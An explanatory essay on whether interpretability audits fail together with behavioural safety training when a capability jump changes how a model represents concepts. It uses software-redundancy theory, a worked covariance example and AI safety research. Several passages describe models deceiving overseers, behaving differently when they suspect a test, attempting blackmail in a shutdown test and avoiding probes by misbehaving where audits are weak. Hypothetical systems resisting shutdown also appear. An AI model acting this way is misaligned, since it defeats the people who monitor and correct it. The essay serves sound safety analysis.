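# Interpretability as an independent safeguard when a model's internal representations change with capability

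## What is an interpretability audit, and why use it as a second safeguard?

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal activity to find out whether the model is safe, whereas ordinary safety testing looks at what the model writes and does. Companies that build large language models increasingly do both, in the hope that inspecting the internals will catch dangers that the tests miss. How far they can rely on this depends on whether both checks fail in the same cases. Shared failures are the greatest worry when a new model is much more capable than the last one and represents the world in different concepts, because researchers build most tools for reading internals by studying one particular model, and those tools may not work on the new one.

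Suppose a new model has passed all of its developer's usual tests. The developer also has a lie detector, a small classifier that its researchers fitted to last year's model. It reads a model's internal numbers and outputs a score for dishonesty. The researchers run it on the new model, and the scores stay low throughout. How much safer should the developer now believe the model to be?

A model that passes the tests and also scores low on a dishonesty detector may be a good deal safer than one that has only passed the tests. The low score is evidence of honesty if the detector would have flagged most of the dishonest models that pass the tests. But the new model may encode dishonesty somewhere that the old detector does not read. The score would then be low whether or not the model was honest, and the second check would provide reassurance without evidence.

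### Training and testing by outputs

Behavioural alignment means training a model to produce good outputs and testing it by those outputs. In training, people or other models grade the model's answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights to make well-graded answers more likely. Testers then place the model in situations that might bring out bad conduct. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulated workplace in which the company's model Claude receives news that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with compromising information about that engineer. The testers watch whether Claude attempts blackmail.

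A test of this sort measures only how a model behaves when tested, and recent models often recognise tests. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research edited the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Covert actions became more frequent when they removed signs that the model suspected a test, and less frequent when they added such signs. Safety training also made the models say more often that they suspected a test. So we can't tell from a better score alone whether training made a model behave better or recognise tests more readily.

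### Tools for reading the inside

Researchers worry most about a model that deceives the people checking it, so deception is a good running example. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a mild case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Its answer was correct, but the reply misled the user about what the tool had returned. We can't determine from the reply alone whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

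A network turns input text into output text by computing with numbers. The list of numbers that one layer produces for a given input is an *activation*. In the largest Gemma 3 model that Kumar (2026) examined in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, each of the 62 layers produces 5,376 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one).

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read one property from activations. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

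P(deception | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. They come from labelled examples. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute asked models which country a famous city is in, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and double down. They then asked whether the model had lied, and trained the probe on the activation at its "yes" or "no". They set the alarm threshold so that the probe fired on 1% of ordinary chat answers. On the arithmetic case, such a probe would give a single score with no explanation for it.

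A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that stands for one concept. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, but a single neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). To get around this, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of patterns while using only a few at a time: *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, with nearly all of the *a*'s at zero. Many of the patterns *d* match something a person can name. In the arithmetic case, the researchers found one feature for numbers ending in 91 and another for numbers ending in 92.

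(Whether anyone needs the dictionary is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that people can read most neurons directly and that weak tools had made them look jumbled. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If they are right, audits may get simpler, though someone would still have to read the neurons of each new model afresh.)

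An auditor can use features to see which concepts are active in a model, and circuits to see what the model does with them. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gives an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When a user asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". For the rigged tool, the researchers estimated how much each feature had contributed to the final answer. The model had worked out a number ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this result contributed more to the answer than the 92 the tool returned.

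A *natural language autoencoder* is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60 to 80% of the variance. The training objective does not require the text to be true, and the texts sometimes mention details that appear nowhere in the conversation, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims.

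For the 491 reply, the autoencoder's texts mentioned deception and an incorrect answer only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The circuit analysis supports the part of this account about the early calculation. The only evidence that the model had no plan is that the autoencoder's texts didn't mention deception before the answer.

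These tools fall roughly into two groups that Sharkey and colleagues distinguish. To use a probe, researchers choose a concept and look for where the model encodes it. With sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, they start from the network's own parts and try to work out what those parts do. The distinction matters because a model's *ontology*, the set of concepts in which it represents the world, need not match a human one. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, so nobody would have thought to train a probe for it.

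"Deception" could have the same problem on a larger scale. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata calls it "a useful initial frame" and expects the building blocks of deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for safety. Kumar's experiments provide some evidence for this. A probe restricted to the single direction of greatest variation in the activations performed far worse than one that could use five or more directions, and probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on another.

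### Why add a layer

Engineers who guard against rare disasters seldom rely on one barrier. They use several, a practice called defence in depth. Each barrier is a *safeguard layer*, meant to catch what the others miss. The usual picture, from the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents, is a stack of Swiss cheese slices. A hazard gets through only where the holes in every slice line up, so even fairly weak layers can protect well together if their holes are in different places.

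Several protections can fail from one underlying cause, which safety engineers call a *common-cause failure*. For example, a single power cut stops two cooling pumps that share a power line. Because of such failures, the probability that two layers fail together can be far higher than their separate failure rates suggest.

An audit is likely to miss different problems than behavioural tests do. A deceptive model can pass behavioural tests by giving whatever answers its testers hope to see. Amodei compares testing by conversation with looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. How they answer may reveal something, but nobody would rely on it. To pass an audit as well, the model would have to disguise the computation that produces the deception while still carrying it out, which seems much harder.

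Training gives the argument some further support, because it puts strong pressure on a model's outputs to look friendly and safe but no comparable pressure on its activations. The activations are therefore less likely to have become misleading. This no longer holds if a developer starts to penalise the model for its probe scores. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan, which developers would use alongside training much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He expected such a scan to be reliable even for very advanced models within five to ten years.

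### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and once accepted this argument, responded to it in May 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda agrees that external behaviour is a poor guide to whether a capable model is deceptive, but objects that people hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Interpretability tools make errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda sees no way for either method to reach high reliability, which he defines as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough.

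Much of the difficulty is that finding a deception circuit is definite evidence, but an auditor who finds none may have missed it. Auditors have also identified only a small share of the concepts in a model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts. Even a full list of a model's parts would not be enough, because the parts can work in combination. After Cammarata's essay appeared, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reported Nanda's worry that a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world.

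Nanda's post still recommends looking inside models as part of a portfolio of imperfect checks, because interpretability can add "a valuable source of de-correlated signal". Testers can also improve the behavioural checks by putting the same question to many copies of a model and comparing the answers, or by editing a model's reasoning so that the model appears to have ruled out being tested. Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction for lie detectors. Their *weak hope* is that a detector helps as one auditing tool among many. Their *strong hope* is that it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", with a probability of at least 95%.

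The portfolio needs only the weak hope to hold, but the interpretability signal must be de-correlated from the other safeguards' signals. Is it de-correlated today, and if so, does it stay that way as models become more capable?

The evidence from present models is mixed, and somewhat discouraging for lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe and a classifier that uses the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no". They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told the model to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's sex, and accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

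Each of those models had newly fitted detectors, so outdated detectors cannot explain the drop. The probe built on "did you lie?" still scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, made the model hide its belief about the user's sex. This suggests that the training itself weakened the reading, and a shared cause like that would make both safeguards fail together. It is only a hint, since all 13 models derive from two closely related ones.

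Some probe failures can be fixed with more varied training data. Kumar's probes separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly on clean data, with an AUC of 0.998 or more. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) When the model wrote like a pirate or a Shakespearean character, the AUC fell sharply, reaching chance in the 27-billion-parameter model. After Kumar added four of the eight writing styles to the training data, the AUC on the other four recovered to 0.983. However, the probe may be detecting the instruction to deceive, which a model that deceives unprompted would not have received. In 29 to 41% of the examples labeled "deceptive", the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie, and the probe separated those from honest answers just as well as it separated real lies.

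A *capability jump* is a gain in ability large enough that tools validated before it need testing again. It may bring a *representation change*, which is any change in how or where a model encodes a concept, or in which concepts it has. A *stale tool* is a probe, dictionary or circuit account that researchers fitted to an earlier model and that no longer reads the current one correctly. The fear is that one jump could both take a model beyond the situations its training prepared it for and leave auditors with stale tools.

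Greater capability does not by itself make a model's internals harder to read. Across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, Cooney and colleagues found that detectors caught prompted lies better in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But they trained new detectors for every model, as Kumar did for every size of Gemma. Neither experiment ran a probe trained on one model on that model's successor, which is what the developer with last year's lie detector has done.

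## What does it take for two safeguards to fail independently?

Two safeguards fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities, so combining several weak safeguards can give strong protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together one time in ten, and using ten techniques gives no more protection than using one.

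The developer with last year's lie detector needs to know where its two safeguards fall between these extremes. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, and most of the useful theory comes from their work.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers who build safety-critical systems can't rule out programming errors, so some have several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. If there are only two versions, it falls back to a safe state when they disagree. Airbus used two programs in this way to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

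In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Once a program had passed 200 random test cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

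Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together in two cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number. The test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

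Some of the programmers made the same mistake without talking to each other. Four of them compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson later wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the joint failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two programs can therefore fail together without sharing a fault, as long as the same inputs trigger their different faults.

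The *Reply* answers Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some former students, who argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that their critics had ever tested for independence. A NASA experiment tested 20 programs written using a process close to the one the critics recommended, and again found that they did not fail independently. The result also seems to hold for AI-written programs. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents write 48 versions of the same launch-interceptor program, using 23 different models, and found substantial joint failure.

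Redundancy still helps even when failures are correlated. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while a majority vote among three failed in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in roughly 0.0001% of cases. An engineer who assumed independence and multiplied the failure rates would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

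### Why unrelated mistakes coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why even perfectly separate teams should expect this. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input *x*, and pick two programs at random. On that particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

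P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. The term E[θ]² is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Whenever difficulty varies, one program's failure is evidence that the input was a hard one, and this makes it more likely that the other program fails too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is ½(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.26.

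That difference is tiny, but it becomes large when failures are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example in which no program ever fails on the easiest input, which makes up 99% of use. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time overall, but when one program fails, the chance that a second also fails is about 64%.

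The variance formula applies to two safeguards made in the same way, so it may be too pessimistic for training a model and reading its activations, which are different activities. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams produce by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it measures whether inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. The covariance can be negative if one method is strong where the other is weak, in which case the two fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

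There is empirical evidence for this possibility. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to two ways of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to the case of a model that developers both test and audit. The data came from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway-signalling programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by running functional tests.

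In one program, the code readers tended to miss the faults that the testers found. One reader and one tester together would miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent. In the other program, readers and testers were slightly more likely to miss the same faults, so the pair would miss 19.9% rather than the 19.4% expected under independence. The average miss rates were nearly the same in both programs, but the faults were different. Each program had only eight faults, so these estimates are rough, but they show that the same two methods can complement each other on one program and overlap on another.

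### The formula for a model that has been trained and audited

The same reasoning applies to AI. Let *x* be everything about a new model and its situation that might affect both safeguards, such as the model's capability and training. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the model is misaligned in condition *x*, despite its behavioural training and tests. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that an interpretability audit would miss the misalignment if it were there. The chance of undetected misalignment in condition *x* is *a*(*x*)*b*(*x*), and the overall chance is the average of this product over *x*.

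The covariance of *a* and *b* is the average of (*a* − E[*a*])(*b* − E[*b*]). Multiplying this out gives Cov(*a*,*b*) = E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*], and therefore

P(undetected misalignment) = E[*a*(*x*)*b*(*x*)] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*,*b*)

Suppose that models turn out misaligned 10% of the time, and that the audit's miss rate is 20% when averaged over all conditions. Independence gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or one undetected misaligned model in fifty. Now suppose that one new model in ten is the result of a capability jump, and that both safeguards are much worse after a jump. The numbers are invented, but they leave both averages exactly where they were:

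| Condition | Probability | Misaligned, *a* | Audit would miss it, *b* | Both, *ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| Jump | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.3575 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0425 |

The overall risk is 0.0425, more than twice what it would be if the safeguards failed independently, and the covariance of 0.0225 accounts for the difference. After a jump, the risk is about 0.36, nearly 50 times the risk without one. Only one model in ten has a jump, but these models account for 84% of undetected misalignment.

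The audit is still worth having after a jump, but it reduces the risk by only about a third, from 0.55 to 0.36, compared with 85% without a jump. A developer who had tried the audit only on modest upgrades would have measured the 85% reduction and might reasonably have expected it to continue.

The average miss rate of 20% is also misleading because more than half of the misaligned models in this example come from jumps, where the audit is weak. As a result, the audit misses 42.5% of the misaligned models.

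When two safeguards each rarely fail, even a small chance that one cause disables both can account for most of the risk that they fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, makes this point about protective barriers in general. For example, two independent barriers that each fail one time in a thousand fail together one time in a million. If a single event also disables both one time in ten thousand, joint failure becomes about a hundred times as likely, and improving either barrier alone would barely change that.

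### Different methods are no guarantee

The formula doesn't imply that behavioural training and an interpretability audit fail independently just because they are very different methods. The covariance is zero if one of the rates is the same in all conditions, or if the variations in the two rates happen to cancel out. In the example, an audit that missed 20% of misaligned models with or without a jump would bring the overall risk back to 0.02 and the risk after a jump down to 0.11. Independence therefore depends on whether *b*(*x*) rises in the conditions where *a*(*x*) does. It could do so even if the training and the audit failed for different reasons, just as unrelated bugs made Knight and Leveson's programs fail on the same inputs.

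An aircraft may carry several speed sensors that work on different physical principles, so that ice or a blockage is less likely to disable them all. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini accept that this variety protects against physical failures, but argue that the protection doesn't extend to design faults in the software that processes the readings. They conclude that how far the failures depend on each other has to be measured.

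Measuring it is hard, though, even for ordinary software. To be 99% confident that a protection system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands, engineers need to see it respond correctly to about 4,600 in a row. An AI developer releases a handful of major models a year, and only some of these involve a jump. Researchers can build misaligned models on purpose and audit those, but such tests estimate *b*(*x*) for today's models and give no direct information about *b*(*x*) for a much more capable one.

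Some data on how AI safeguards fail together come from a different setting, defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven such defences. Two were probes that read the model's hidden states, and the others included text filters and a safety classifier. In all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, the defences tended to fail on the same attacks, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. When the researchers compared only attacks of similar difficulty, almost all of these correlations disappeared.

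Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern. The defences had no special link to one another, but some attacks were hard for all of them. This still matters to a developer, who can't choose to face only the easy attacks. However, all seven defences protected the same model against the same attacker, and which pair stayed correlated depended on how the researchers labelled the data. The researchers concluded that their data couldn't settle whether there was a specific shared mechanism.

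### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Nobody has the data to estimate *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) for advanced AI, so Dung and Mai tried to work out by argument which conditions would defeat which safety techniques. Leonard Dung, a philosopher, told the magazine Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI, although several leading companies say they practise it. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. In the formula, this is a value of *x* at which the failure rate is high.

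They consider seven such conditions:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety;
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models become deceptive early in their development;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general;
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
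- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

Their seven techniques range from training on human feedback, the standard form of behavioural alignment, to proposals that would replace today's training methods. They judge human feedback to be vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. For instance, people can't reliably grade answers far beyond their own abilities, and a deceptive model can behave well until its training is over. Training on feedback from another AI and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are each vulnerable to six. All three techniques add to the same basic training process, so they share nearly all their weaknesses.

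Interpretability comes out much better. Dung and Mai represent it by *representation engineering*, in which researchers show a model examples of a concept such as honesty, find the matching direction in its activations, and then strengthen or weaken that direction to change how the model behaves. They rate it as vulnerable to only two conditions. A model that becomes deceptive before researchers apply the technique might manage to trick it. And if researchers use the technique in training, the model may learn to deceive more effectively instead of becoming honest. (Their later discussion mentions only early deception, but the table and the reasoning behind it include both.)

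Human feedback also fails under both conditions. So even on this favourable rating, both techniques are weak against a model that deceives its overseers, which is the case that worries people most. Dung and Mai still conclude that interpretability is an important part of defence in depth, because its failure modes are distributed differently from those of the other techniques.

They rate representation engineering as *not* vulnerable to extreme or sudden growth in capabilities, which is their most important rating for the problem of capability jumps. They argue that it finds the circuits that drive a behaviour, and so "will likely work against systems with arbitrarily high performance", and they add that the speed of progress is not particularly relevant.

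This argument seems to assume that the technique still finds the right circuits after a jump, which is the point in doubt. Dung and Mai themselves write in their introduction that representation engineering might fail if important behaviours are "not linked to stable internal representations". A jump that reorganised a model's concepts could break that link, at least for a direction that researchers had found in an earlier model.

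Dung and Mai may assume that researchers will find the direction afresh in each new model. That would make the rating easier to defend, because a new model would only need some consistent representation of honesty, even if it differed from the old one. But researchers would still have to choose the examples and judge whether the result looked right, which could become harder with a model far more capable than they are. Dung and Mai accept a similar worry about AI feedback, which they rate as vulnerable to jumps because nobody has shown that it works when the model giving feedback is much weaker than the model in training. A lie detector validated only on weaker models seems to deserve the same caution.

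Their rating also concerns a different use of interpretability. They cover only techniques that make a model safe through training or design, not monitoring or safety evaluations. Representation engineering changes a model's activations, so researchers can check whether the behaviour changes as they intended. If an audit only reads activations and finds nothing, researchers have no such check on the result. But an audit that isn't used in training doesn't teach the model to evade it, so one of the two weaknesses in the table may not apply.

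Dung and Mai, whose paper was published in conference proceedings in July 2026, call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Even if every entry in their table were right, it would show only that two techniques are weak under the same condition. It would not show how likely that condition is or how badly each technique performs under it, and the covariance depends on both.

### When the model is looking for the gap

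Most of this theory is about unintended failures. In a comment on Foom's article about Dung and Mai's paper, a reader objected that the theory therefore doesn't fit advanced AI. An intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated weaknesses coincide, so the reader saw little point in studying whether they are correlated. The article's author accepted the criticism.

The objection is right that if researchers estimate an audit's miss rate from models that aren't trying to hide, the estimate will be too low for a model that is. The formula still holds, because *b*(*x*) is the chance of missing a misaligned model, which includes the effect of anything the model does to avoid detection. But a deceptive model may be able to influence the conditions it is in, for example by misbehaving only on tasks where it expects the audit to be weak. The developer then needs to consider the worst conditions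 the model can bring about, because an average over ordinary use would underestimate the risk.

The usual reply is that the model can exploit a gap in every layer only if it knows what the layers are. It can't easily find out by experiment, because a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and the developer can keep details secret, such as which probes it runs and their thresholds. As long as the model is unsure of these, whether it gets past all the layers is a matter of probability. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) take a similar view of computer systems under deliberate attack. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, they argue that the probabilistic approach is valid for security too, and that some basic lessons from reliability carry over. By contrast, some security experts had argued that redundancy is useless against a systematic attacker unless the layers differ, and that even different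 layers are of doubtful value.

How much the reply helps depends on how much the model knows. Researchers publish most of their auditing methods, and language models learn from published text, so a model may well know the general approach even if it has never seen the particular probe. To fool the probe, the model would also need some control over its own activations. Both the knowledge and the control probably increase with capability. If they do, *b*(*x*) would go up after a jump even if the model's concepts and the tools for reading them were unchanged.

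## Why might one jump in capability defeat both the alignment and the audit?

The worked example assumed that a capability jump makes a model more likely to be misaligned and also makes an audit more likely to miss the misalignment. The argument for expecting this of real models has four premises:

1. At some point, a model's abilities carry over to domains far beyond its training.
2. As this happens, the model comes to represent the world in different concepts.
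3. Its good behaviour, which it learned in terms of the old concepts, does not carry over.
4. Audit tools that researchers fitted to the old concepts no longer read the model correctly.

If all four are true, a single jump in capability raises both the chance of misalignment and the audit's miss rate. Most of the published debate is about whether abilities carry over further than good behaviour does. The change in the model's concepts gets less attention, but without it there is no obvious reason for the audit to fail at the same time as the alignment.

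### Why good behaviour might not carry over

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gave the best-known version of the argument. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some AI system will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the system's alignment to fail at the same time.

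Soares imagines a developer that trains its systems in video games and simulated worlds. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and finds that they also answer moral questions well. Every test suggests that alignment is easy. After the jump in capability, what the systems learned about accurate reasoning still works in new domains, but the shutdown training stops working. A system may then deceive its operators if that helps it avoid being shut down.

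Soares argues that capable systems tend to end up with similar skills because many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, but nothing comparable pulls their goals towards the ones their developers want. The same skills help with almost any goal, and a system can pursue almost any goal better if nobody shuts it down, so becoming more capable works against training it to accept shutdown.

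His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes whose instincts, such as hunger and sexual desire, led them to pass on their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they kept these instincts rather than adopting gene-spreading as their aim, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that human abilities grew rapidly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation. Once culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of what people had learned, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution had been improving the species. He argues that AI developers can't get a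 similar speedup, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace doubt that evolution's "alignment" of humans failed at all. They point out that people still have children, mostly want them, and have not gone extinct. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, summarises their replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's account of human progress leaves out how people judge which ideas make sense and build on those, as well as passing ideas on.

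Soares's reasoning doesn't require the model's concepts to change. A model could keep all its old concepts, get better at planning, and start to resist shutdown because it can now work out that shutdown would interfere with its goals. A deception probe built for the previous version might still work and catch it. Soares therefore gives a reason to expect alignment to fail, but expecting the audit to fail too requires a further argument.

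### Why the concepts might change too

Byrnes describes a loop in which people come up with ideas, keep the ones that are coherent, and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data. An AI that could do this in every domain would keep discovering new options and new ways of thinking. Byrnes worries that obedience the AI learned beforehand may not survive a process that is "repeatedly changing its ontology".

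Byrnes illustrates how this could go wrong with a story about Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. Suppose that future medicine replaces DNA with a synthetic molecule that can't get cancer. Whether Ev would be pleased depends on whether she cared about DNA in particular or about any molecule that carries heredity, and nothing in her test environment separated the two. Training data can leave the same kind of gap, so a model may behave well in every case its trainers thought of and later draw a distinction that the training data didn't cover.

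Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not yet have this loop to any significant degree. AI has since made great progress in mathematics. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a recent model resolving one open problem after another. However, computers can check formal proofs, and Byrnes was mainly concerned with subjects such as law and military strategy, where no such check exists.

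If a model keeps learning while people use it, its concepts may change after the audit, even without a new release. Byrnes therefore doubts that inspecting a model before release can give high confidence, and sees more promise in using interpretability tools while it runs.

Victoria Krakovna, also an AI safety researcher, and several colleagues divided Soares's scenario into three main claims: capabilities generalise to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work stop working, and people fail to intervene in time. In their version, the capabilities need not all generalise together, and the change need not be sudden.

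Some of the proposed mechanisms would leave the model's weights unchanged. For example, a model might build up notes in an external memory until they make it much more capable, or read an explanation that teaches it a better way to reason. The developer would then have no new model to audit. A feature dictionary fitted to those weights might still become unreliable, because the model would produce activations unlike the ones in the dictionary's training data.

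The strong form of the claim that alignment techniques stop working is that the old techniques are fundamentally inadequate and only qualitatively different ones will work. The weak form is that some techniques fail on the more powerful system, for instance because interpretability tools don't detect its deceptive reasoning. One member of the group later wrote that most such failures would probably not be of the strong kind.

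Under the weak form, researchers may only need to fit a new probe to the new model to restore the audit. Under the strong form, a new probe may not help, perhaps because people can no longer tell which of the model's answers are deceptive and so can't label the training examples. But the weak form is enough for a common-cause failure if the developer relies on the old tools before anyone replaces them.

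### Five kinds of representation change

"The concepts change" could mean several things, each of which affects the tools differently. The table shows what an auditor using tools fitted to the earlier model would see after each kind of change.

| What changes | Old probe | Old feature dictionary | Old circuit account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept's direction rotates or shifts | Scores separate the classes less well, or all scores rise or fall together | The concept's feature responds more weakly, and the dictionary rebuilds activations less accurately | The order of steps may still be right, but the directions are out of date |
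| A concept splits, or merges with another | Some cases go undetected after a split; false alarms appear after a merger | One feature covers only part of the old concept, or responds to two different things | It explains some cases and fails on others |
| A concept appears that nobody has labelled | The score has no bearing on the new concept | The concept has no entry, so it is spread over unrelated features or left out of the rebuilt activation | A step is missing |
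| A computation moves | The score is low because the probe reads the old layer or token | Familiar features are inactive in the old place | The old pathway exists but no longer affects the answer |
| The model uses an unchanged representation differently | The score is as accurate as before | The features look the same | It gives the old use, until someone repeats the analysis |

Suppose an earlier model has a single direction for misleading the user, and its successor has separate directions for saying something false and leaving something out. If the two new directions are at right angles and the old probe points halfway between them, it is 45 degrees from each and picks up each kind of deception with about 71% of its former strength. If the probe lines up with false statements alone, it misses omissions completely, and would have passed the model that answered 491 without mentioning the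 conflicting tool result.

A new concept is harder to deal with, because auditors don't know what to look for. Similarly, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but doesn't know what they will be, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Researchers can train a new feature dictionary, and it may well contain a pattern for the new concept, but someone still has to work out what the pattern means, as researchers did with the network that used Fourier transforms for clock arithmetic.

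The computation most likely to move is the reasoning that models now write out before they answer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning internally. This would weaken monitors that read the text more than tools that read activations, since the reasoning would still be somewhere in the activations. The two safeguards could then complement each other. But a probe trained only on activations from the written reasoning would fail along with the text monitor.

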